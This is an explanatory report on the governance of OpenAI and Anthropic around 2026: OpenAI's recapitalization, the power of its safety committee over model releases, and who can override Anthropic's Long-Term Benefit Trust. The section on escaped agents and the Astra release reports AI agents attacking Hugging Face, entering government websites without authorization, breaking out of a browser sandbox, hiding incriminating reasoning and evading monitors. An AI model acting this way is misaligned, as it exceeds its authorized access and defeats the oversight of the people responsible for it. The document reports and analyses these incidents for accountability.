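It also became harder to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The nonprofit's board could once do so by a simple majority. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors. The e-commerce newsletter relayed an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

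Schizer reportedly calculated that Altman needed only two allies to avoid dismissal, but under the current rule he would have needed three, because OpenAI Group then had six nonemployee directors and four votes were enough to dismiss him. Appointments announced since then bring the number of nonemployee directors to eight. Dismissing Altman would now take six of their votes, so three allies could still save him. Under the old rule, he would need five allies on the Foundation board, which now has eleven members including him.

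If the newsletter's account is accurate, this change meets the definition of entrenchment. A majority of the Foundation's board could still get around it by replacing OpenAI Group's directors with people willing to dismiss Altman. But that takes two steps instead of one, and most of the people voting on the first step would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues.

### How the two structures divide a very large profit

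The nonprofit gave up a claim that paid out only after extraordinary success and received one that pays out at any level of success. Suppose investors had put $10 billion into the old company, with their total returns capped at 100 times that, or $1 trillion. If the company distributed $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 trillion. With 26% of ordinary shares, it would instead get $1.3 trillion, and the other shareholders would get $3.7 trillion.

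The result reverses if profits are smaller. If the company distributed $500 billion, all of it would fall below the investors' cap, so the nonprofit would get nothing from its claim on the excess, while its 26% stake would bring in $130 billion.

More generally, let *P* be the total profit distributed and *C* the most that investors could take under the cap. Once *P* exceeds *C*, the nonprofit's old claim is worth *P* − *C*, and its new claim is worth 0.26*P*. The two are equal when *P* = *C*/0.74, or about 1.35 times the cap.

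| Total distributed | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The example uses an invented sum for the investment and leaves out the nonprofit's old equity of about 2%, future dilution and the warrant. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied just before the conversion. With $100 billion invested on the same terms, the old claim would have been worth more than the new one only above $13.5 trillion. The cap existed for the case in which AGI produced wealth on that scale, which would sound absurd for an ordinary company. In that case, most of the wealth now goes to shareholders.

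The warrant gives some of this back. According to OpenAI, it entitles the Foundation to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares grows with the price. The company has not said how many shares the Foundation could receive, so outsiders cannot value the warrant.

Outsiders cannot determine whether the nonprofit got a fair price because the figures are not public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it should have received more than half the company. OpenAI says its board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. The agreement with California depends on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, but it does not make the figures public.

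Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favor speed over caution, since delaying a model could lower the share price. The concern is reasonable, but the old structure had a similar problem. The nonprofit stood to earn most of its money from returns above a cap of 100 times investors' original investment, so it also had a large financial interest in the company's growth.

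### Control of AGI

The nonprofit lost its special authority over AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared it had built AGI. Microsoft now has access through 2032, including to AGI models, and an independent expert panel has to verify any declaration. Fortune reports that Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.

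The panel of outside experts might judge whether AGI has been reached more fairly than OpenAI, which had a financial interest in declaring it early to escape its obligations to Microsoft. But that decision used to come with the power to keep AGI off the market, which the panel does not have. The Foundation would now have to rely on its safety committee or replace OpenAI Group's directors. Neither route clearly covers an AGI system that is safe to release but concentrates wealth or power in a few hands.

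Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss," but concedes that nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. Investors are unlikely to pay full price for a company that might have to give away its most valuable product.

### The same people on both boards

When the recapitalization closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also joined OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. Since the 2026 appointments, all but Kolter and Christiano of the Foundation's eleven directors, nine in total, sit on both boards.

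The conversion changed the directors' duties. Previously, a single board managed the business for the mission alone. Now nine directors sit on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. They owe a duty to the mission when they meet as the Foundation, but on most subjects must balance it against shareholders' returns when they meet as the Group. If the Group's board makes a commercial decision that harms the mission, nine of the eleven people who could overrule it also sit on the board that made it.

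Kolter and Christiano cannot outvote the nine Foundation directors who also sit on the Group board. If all eleven Foundation directors take part, removing a Group director takes six votes, so at least four would have to come from Group board members. Kolter and Christiano can argue, ask questions and keep a decision from being unanimous. Both also serve on the safety committee, where their votes count for more.

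Overlap helps because directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing. The 2023 directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A fully separate Foundation board could have the legal power to act and still find out too late, especially without its own staff. This justifies some overlap, but hardly nine directors out of eleven. Kolter's observer rights show that a director can stay informed without joining the second board.

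The attorneys general required only modest separation between the Foundation's and the Group's boards. The safety committee's chair had to stay off the Group's board from the start, and a second Foundation director had to be off it within a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their different duties from the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent of management, but the Group's board decides who qualifies.

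Christiano was appointed a few weeks before the deadline for the second separate director. Delaware requires two Foundation directors to stay off the Group's board, and he and Kolter meet that condition. California's wording differs slightly. Its October 2025 agreement refers to one "current" director, and Christiano was not yet on the board then. Objecting on that ground would be pedantic, since an outside expert is probably worth more to the Foundation than an existing director who gives up one of two seats.

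Christiano also seems willing to disagree with the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

### What the attorneys general can do now

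OpenAI accepted 20 conditions in all. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of its special shares
- moving either organization's headquarters out of California

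Delaware gets the same notice except for the last item. OpenAI must also notify California in advance of material changes to the safety committee's authority. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not start until the notice is complete. The state can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

This gives an attorney general notice of a change but no right to approve it. One who objects has three weeks to persuade the Foundation to drop the change or go to court. The list also leaves out some important rules, such as OpenAI Group's bylaws on dismissing the chief executive, and changing those can protect a leader without touching the mission or the special shares.

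Still, the attorneys general have more means of supervising OpenAI than they would have had under the 2024 plan, which would have removed the business from charity supervision almost entirely. OpenAI must meet regularly with California officials and publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. Neither side can end the California agreement alone. Not For Private Gain says these terms could produce more active supervision than before the conversion, when the states had broader authority but no fixed schedule for using it.

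The coalition also welcomed a condition that OpenAI Group adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping another project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Delaware's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions." But the commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation, and the coalition says it would have to be there to bind the company.

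Even before the recapitalization, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, suggested that the governance arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic might not be well equipped to ensure safety. But OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalization "maintains the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." This is defensible as a comparison with competitors, since Anthropic's trust has no explicit power to stop a release, but less convincing as a comparison with OpenAI's own past, when the mission came first in every decision.

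### Compliance and the planned stock listing

As of September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to OpenAI Group's charter and no sign that the company had created new voting shares without the Foundation's approval. Of the 20 commitments it reviewed, it rated five as met, eight as presumably met, and four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It found potential violations of the other three, which concerned the mission-only rule on safety, resources for the Foundation and the independence of the Group's directors. The number of "presumably met" ratings shows that the public has little way of checking compliance. The coalition is also a critic of the company, and the potential violations are its accusations, not findings by a regulator.

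The evidence on resources is the most worrying. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but the coalition found no public sign of any staff to oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive of its own. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety." He was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so the remark is limited evidence. But Taylor chairs both boards, and his description is closer to the 2024 plan than to the structure the attorneys general approved.

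The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI has probably begun to fall. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September, which would be about 23% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. Both figures are rough. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, but has not said whether its own 5% would come from new stock or from existing shareholders. If the Foundation supplied the full 5%, it would lose about a fifth of its holding.

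OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026. It had not decided on the timing and said "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because Class N shares can keep their rights while the public buys ordinary stock. But selling new shares would dilute the Foundation further, and investors might ask for simpler rules. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive. The committee's rights are harder to check because the contract containing them is not public.

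## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop the release of a model?

On paper, the committee can stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. But the chief executive ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced delays in 2026. Outsiders know very little about how the committee uses its authority.

### From a shared review to an independent committee

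OpenAI has rebuilt its release oversight several times. The last row of the table assumes that nobody left the committee when Christiano joined.

| Body | Members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, before 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft jointly | Review before release |
| Safety and Security Committee, May 2024 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman and five other employees; Nakasone and Kolter joined that summer | Recommendations to the full board |
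| From September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Delay, along with the full board |
| From October 2025 | The same four | Halt or require safeguards, under a written agreement |
| From September 2026 | The same four and Christiano | Unchanged |

The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to check new models for serious risks before release. It gave Microsoft a say in the decision, but it worked only if both OpenAI and Microsoft submitted their models to it. In June 2024 The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The board had not been asked to approve the test. Sutskever's memo had raised a similar doubt about GPT-4 Turbo.

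The first Safety and Security Committee gave the nonprofit's directors a dedicated body for safety and security, but a weak one. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). According to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*, six of its nine original members were employees, namely Altman and five people who worked for him. Altman was therefore helping to review processes that he was responsible for. Fortune (2024) expected his role to draw scrutiny because the safety researcher Jan Leike had just left, accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products." Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson was more positive, telling reporters that the committee should "help streamline product development while maintaining accountability" (Carrier Management,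 2024).

The biggest transfer of power came in September 2024, when the committee finished its review and recommended its own replacement. Altman, Taylor and the employees lost their seats. Four outside directors gained the authority to delay a launch, though OpenAI said they would exercise it "along with the full board," on which Altman still sat. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members were on that board. The committee also lost the technical staff who had sat on it, which left Kolter as its only AI researcher.

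The October 2025 recapitalization made the committee's position more secure without adding much to its power. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) describes the committee's approval right as "consistent with current practice." But OpenAI's managers can no longer move the committee into the company or quietly weaken it, since the Foundation must now notify the state before any material change. The agreement also places the authority to halt a release with the committee itself, which removes the doubt left by the earlier phrase "along with the full board."

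Christiano's arrival in September 2026 changed the committee's membership but not its formal powers. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the Group's board. If the committee decides by majority, he and Kolter, its only members who are not overlapping directors, need one of the other three votes to stop a model, whereas Kolter needed two before Christiano joined.

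### One release, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a powerful new model is safe enough to release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first, for instance by outside experts.
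3. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could happen, which protections are in place, how well they work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger protections.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

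Everyone who acts in the first five steps answers to the chief executive. He or his delegate appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision for the group. The group cannot block a release by withholding its advice, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it. No one independent of management therefore has a say until the process reaches the safety committee.

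It is unclear how that last step works. The April 2025 framework lets the board reverse a decision, while the agreement with California, made six months later, gives the committee an "effective approval right." A release that needs approval waits until the committee decides, but if the board can only reverse a decision, the release goes ahead unless someone objects in time. The difference matters most when part-time directors are busy, divided or unsure.

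OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, does not settle whether the committee can stop a release, since it refers readers back to the 2025 procedure. The unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company might settle it. Not For Private Gain is skeptical, writing that the committee "supposedly" has an approval right. The agreement with California should prevail if the documents conflict, because OpenAI cannot end it alone. Day-to-day practice may still be closer to the framework, in which the chief executive decides and the committee observes.

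The committee's authority to stop a model that passes the company's tests is useful because the company's leaders also control the tests. The advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or his delegate decides on them. OpenAI presents the committee with material changes to the newer governance framework "for oversight," which is less than asking for its consent.

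The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the competitor's, and find that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. If it did this and a model passed under the lower standard, the rules would allow the advisory group to recommend release and the chief executive to approve it, but the committee could still refuse.

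### What the committee needs from management

The committee gets most of its information from the people it oversees. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and OpenAI has promised it regular technical reports and contact with the safety and security teams. Its members can ask for more, but they have to know what to ask for. Kolter and Christiano can also follow the Group board's discussions, but management normally prepares a board's papers too.

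GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates the difficulty. In tests for OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. With its safeguards on, it refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. A director has to decide whether 91.5% is good enough for a model that can do that much damage, and whether the testers tried hard enough to get around the safeguards. Kolter and Christiano are well qualified to judge this, but they would be judging tests that the company designed, ran and summarized.

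Many of the committee's responsibilities also fall outside the Preparedness Framework, which covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kolter told The Associated Press, in an interview carried by UNB, that the committee considers "the entire spectrum of safety," including chatbots' effects on users' mental health. The framework does not require a report on such risks before a launch, so the committee depends even more on what managers choose to raise.

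The safety committee has no visible staff, and the Foundation's directors could help by providing some. The Foundation can require reasonable support from OpenAI Group, and under the agreement with California, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Employees borrowed from OpenAI Group would only partly solve the problem, because they would return to jobs under the managers whose decisions they had been checking.

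The committee's members have little time to review a model. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and D'Angelo runs Quora. Christiano advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has recused himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and released it two days later. The committee presumably heard earlier, since *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) had reported on August 7 that the company could not rule this out. That still left less than four weeks before the release, and the framework sets no minimum period for the committee's review.

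OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 the company also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies. Internal safety teams like these work for the chief executive, who can reorganize them whenever he likes, so they are not oversight bodies, and closing them does not make him harder to overrule. But the safety committee relies on analysis from inside the company. If no single team now sees all the risks together, as Constantin argues, the committee may not either.

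### The escaped agents and the Astra delays

Not For Private Gain calls the summer of 2026 the "most significant test yet" of the new structure. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28.

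Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization, and it again paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28 it postponed its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent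 at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

OpenAI's accounts of the August pause and the Astra release do not mention the Safety and Security Committee, and neither does Beaumont's report of the September delay. The committee does not appear to have published a statement about the escaped agents. The closest to one is Christiano's personal statement on joining, in which he wrote that recent incidents suggest the danger of AI agents undermining human control is more than theoretical.

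OpenAI's decision to go ahead with Astra is the kind that an independent committee exists to check. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, it still described a revision as future work, and some training of Astra had continued under stricter controls. It released Astra 16 days later.

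OpenAI has a reasonable defense. By the time it formally classified Astra as Critical on September 1, it had strengthened its protections and judged them sufficient. It also found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In one set of tests, Astra never tried to reach forbidden targets, while its predecessor did in 56% of them.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was better than the earlier model at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI wrote the standard, decided when it applied and concluded that the company had met it. The committee may have examined each of those judgments closely or only heard about them in a briefing.

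### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

The committee is not publicly known to have delayed or changed any release. The Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had ever done so, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay them, but gave no example.

OpenAI has tied only one committee review to a named model, the 2024 review of o1, and has not disclosed whether the committee asked for changes. The first o1 models came out on September 12, three days before the written resolution that set out the independent committee's authority, so the review may have happened before the committee could delay a release.

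None of this is evidence that the committee has never used its power. Such evidence would be minutes showing that it approved every model without conditions, or a member's sworn testimony that it had never objected. The committee could have privately asked for stronger safeguards, and managers could have adopted them and announced the resulting delay as their own decision. Managers might also have held a model back because they expected the committee to refuse it. In either case, the committee would be working well, and the public would have seen the same things.

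The committee has probably never openly blocked a model that Altman was determined to release, because such a confrontation would be hard to keep secret at a company whose internal disputes reach the press so often. OpenAI's silence in August also counts slightly against the idea that the committee led the pause, since the company was trying to show that it took safety seriously and an intervention by independent directors would have been good evidence of that. The delays show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes slow down, but the halt authority was written for cases where managers refuse to, and the delays aren't evidence of what would happen then.

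California officials meet regularly with OpenAI and are entitled to see the contract on the committee's approval right. They could ask how many releases the committee has reviewed, how long it had for each, and whether it ever required a change. OpenAI could also publish this information without revealing anything about a model's design.

### Why Christiano joined

Christiano joined because he thinks the danger is close and OpenAI could significantly reduce it. He put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but warned that these numbers are his personal judgment and do not come from a precise model.

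Christiano argues that once AI can do all AI research, each improvement will produce more and better machine researchers, which can make further improvements. He thinks this loop could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in almost a decade, and he expects it to lead to superintelligent systems. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If superintelligence arrives before much more reliable alignment methods, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

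He believes an acceptable level of safety would take national and international coordination, but he thinks companies can do a lot on their own, including slowing development when necessary, sharing evidence about risks and working toward common standards. He therefore seems more likely than most directors to vote for a delay. He had no say over GPT-6 Astra, which came out six days before OpenAI announced his appointment. The delay to GPT-6.1 came 19 days after that announcement, but the timing alone is not enough evidence to credit him with it.

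Christiano's presence could also make the committee look stronger than it is. A company gains credibility when a well-known critic of the industry's safeguards joins its board, whether or not he influences its decisions. Christiano seems aware of this, and wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and every other AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

By that standard, outsiders can give OpenAI some credit for the pauses of 2026, which were costly and unprecedented for the company. They cannot credit or blame the committee, because they cannot tell what it did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the outside evaluators the company admitted in November. These evaluators may make claims about OpenAI's models and safeguards easier to check, but they are unlikely to reveal how the committee votes, because their assignment covers alignment,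 safeguards and monitoring systems.

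## Who can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Since Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, the seven co-founders and the employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside investors could once have done so with a large enough supermajority, but they probably now need the founders' votes as well. Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, it has more power than the safety committee that checks OpenAI's executives, but it is less protected. Those executives cannot abolish the committee unless the OpenAI Foundation's board agrees and California's attorney general gets advance notice.

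### The design of 2023

Anthropic planned for the trust almost from its founding. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the plan and spent a year searching for people to serve. When it closed its Series C funding round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave all of it to the trust.

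Class T let the trust elect and remove one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, according to Morley and colleagues. The timing depended on dates and fundraising milestones, but the trust was to have a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure. It also thought that young companies work best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as a company's effects on outsiders grow. The same amendment gave Series C and later investors a board seat.

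The trust also gets notice before certain major actions. Examples that loops found in the September 2026 charter include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trust can't veto an action through this notice, but it has time to press its directors to object. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave everyday commercial decisions alone and deal with rarer problems, such as making sure that executives test future models for catastrophic risks even when a competitor might launch first.

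*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus for the current rules on choosing trustees. A majority of the sitting trustees appoints each new one, and trustees may serve any number of one-year terms. The trustees must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. At least one founder therefore has time to argue against an appointment before it is made.

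Anthropic expected the trustees to consent to most changes to the arrangement, and intended the stockholders' override as a last resort. The supermajorities required for an override would rise as the trust gained power, because by then Anthropic would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

### How the override changed

Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI models to check its entries against documents, paraphrases the thresholds for overriding the Trust in an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. At first, stockholders needed either majorities of particular classes of stock or 75% of all voting power. The general threshold later rose to 85%, and the 75% figure then applied only to the founders' voting common stock. The wiki calls these "options," which suggests that stockholders could choose between them.

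An 85% rule is strong protection because holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes can block a change. The route through class majorities offered much weaker protection. According to the wiki, the founders also had a special role in the override before they received extra votes.

The wiki is less clear about when the 85% rule began. One entry puts it in November 2024. Another puts it a year after the trust's powers finished phasing in. That entry seems to date the final phase to November 2024, which would put the start of the stricter rule in November 2025.

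| Date | Change | Overriding the trust without its consent |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic creates Class T; the trust's seats phase in | Majorities of particular stock classes, or 75% of voting power |
| November 2024 or November 2025 | The stricter threshold takes effect | 85% of voting power, or an option involving 75% of the founders' voting common stock |
| February 2026 | The trust gains the right to elect four of seven directors | Not known to have changed |
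| September 17, 2026 | Anthropic combines the trust's 1,000 shares into one | No procedure in the charter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic issues the founders' Class F share and authorizes Class E for employees | Founders and employees together |

By September 2026 the override was no longer in the charter. loops found that converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent, as well as supermajorities of several other classes. But loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could still dissolve the trust under the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter alone therefore made the trust look safer than it probably was.

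### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The trust was slow to use its power over the board. According to Zinner, it gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. Anthropic announced in April that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, apparently to the fourth seat. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and loops presumes that a conflict of interest was the reason. The trust had not replaced him as of October 7, so its directors seem to have held a majority of the seats for only a few weeks before the offering.

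The empty seat mattered because it left the board with six members that summer, so votes could tie. The trust had elected Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

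Although the trust controlled the board on paper, chief executive Dario Amodei had the deciding vote whenever the trust's three directors opposed the other three. If the trust's directors had voted to delay a model and the others had voted to release it, Amodei would have broken the tie in favor of release.

In a vote to dismiss Amodei, his conflict of interest would presumably have prevented him from using the casting vote. But a tied motion ordinarily fails anyway, so the trust's directors would still have needed Razavi's vote. If the conflict had also barred Amodei from voting at all, they could have won 3–2 without her.

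Nobody took the majority away from the trustees, and they could have restored it at any time by appointing a director. The vacancy is therefore poor evidence that the founders were entrenching themselves and better evidence that part-time trustees can be slow. A good candidate may have been hard to find, since Anthropic does business with much of the technology industry and the director could not have serious conflicts. But four months is a long time to leave the deciding seat empty while a company rewrites its charter for a public offering.

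It is unclear whether the trust filled the seat before the offering closed on November 20, or whether the new charter kept the casting vote. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports a separate vacancy among the five trustee positions. With only four trustees in office, their votes can also split evenly.

### The trustees' changing expertise

Of the original five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other four were Jason Matheny, head of the policy research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supports effective altruism projects; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

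Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust. By late October he was no longer among the trustees Lichtenberg listed, who were Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs joined in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put growing pressure on Anthropic's unusual governance.

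None of the four is known mainly for research on AI safety, although Anthropic still names that field first when describing the trustees' expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The difference would matter if the trustees had to judge whether tests supported executives' claim that a model was safe. Christiano could have questioned the tests himself, while the current trustees would have to know whom to ask. Stubbs does have similar experience as a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

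The newer trustees have other strengths. Anthropic quotes Shah praising Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" during the financial crisis. A former Federal Reserve chair has little to gain from pleasing a company's founders and is used to making unpopular decisions on incomplete information. If the trust ever has to dismiss directors during a public fight, that experience may matter more than knowledge of machine learning. The trustees would still be better placed with both, and they could fill their empty seat with someone who knows machine learning.

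Bernanke will also contribute to Anthropic's economic research. Anthropic says the trustees advise its leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. This work helps the trustees understand the company, but regularly advising executives may make it harder for them to confront those executives.

### Three years of secrecy

For most of its history, the trust operated under an agreement that the public could not read. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees. Without the agreement, outsiders could not tell whether the trustees would keep their authority if a large group of stockholders objected.

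The certificate made the trust hard to override by requiring 75% or 85% of the votes, but other documents that bear on the question stayed private. The charter implied that the trust was party to a separate voting agreement, and loops worried that this agreement might commit the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. As late as October 22, 2026, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Bilanz called the trust opaque and reported that Anthropic had not disclosed its terms, even though the company was already courting public investors.

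Four days later, securities disclosure largely ended the secrecy. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement. It also lists a stockholders' agreement, but no document called a voting agreement. Voting agreements commonly end when a private company goes public, so the old one may no longer apply.

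The disclosure strengthened oversight because trustees, employees and shareholders can now hold each other to published rules. But it came late, as Anthropic had described the trust as a public safeguard since 2023 and could have released the agreement at any time without selling shares.

### What public investors bought

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Class A stock as a whole carries 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, so a holder of one-tenth of it has just under 5%. Popular AI notes that selling more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

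The large business partners have even less formal say. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside the offering. After both sales, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N, according to Zinner. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares, so the fund does not give anyone extra votes either.

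The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. In September, those three were to be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a person Anthropic had not yet named, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Zinner notes in a diagram of these rights that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If someone outside the trust can use this requirement to reject a candidate, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority.

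A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, so four people can settle any ordinary shareholder vote. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which puts their combined stake at roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. That would reduce their stake to about 2% but leave their control of the Class F share unchanged, because a founder can keep a say over it even after giving away 98% of their stock.

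The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, Reuters reported in KSL, even though the trust was meant to restrain her and the other founders.

### Who can overrule the trust now

Mowshowitz describes an override in which the founders act through Class F shares and the employees through Class E shares, which Anthropic does not issue to the co-founders. According to Popular AI, Class E votes on specified protections. Neither group can overrule the trust alone, so the trust's main protection against the founders is that they need the employees' agreement.

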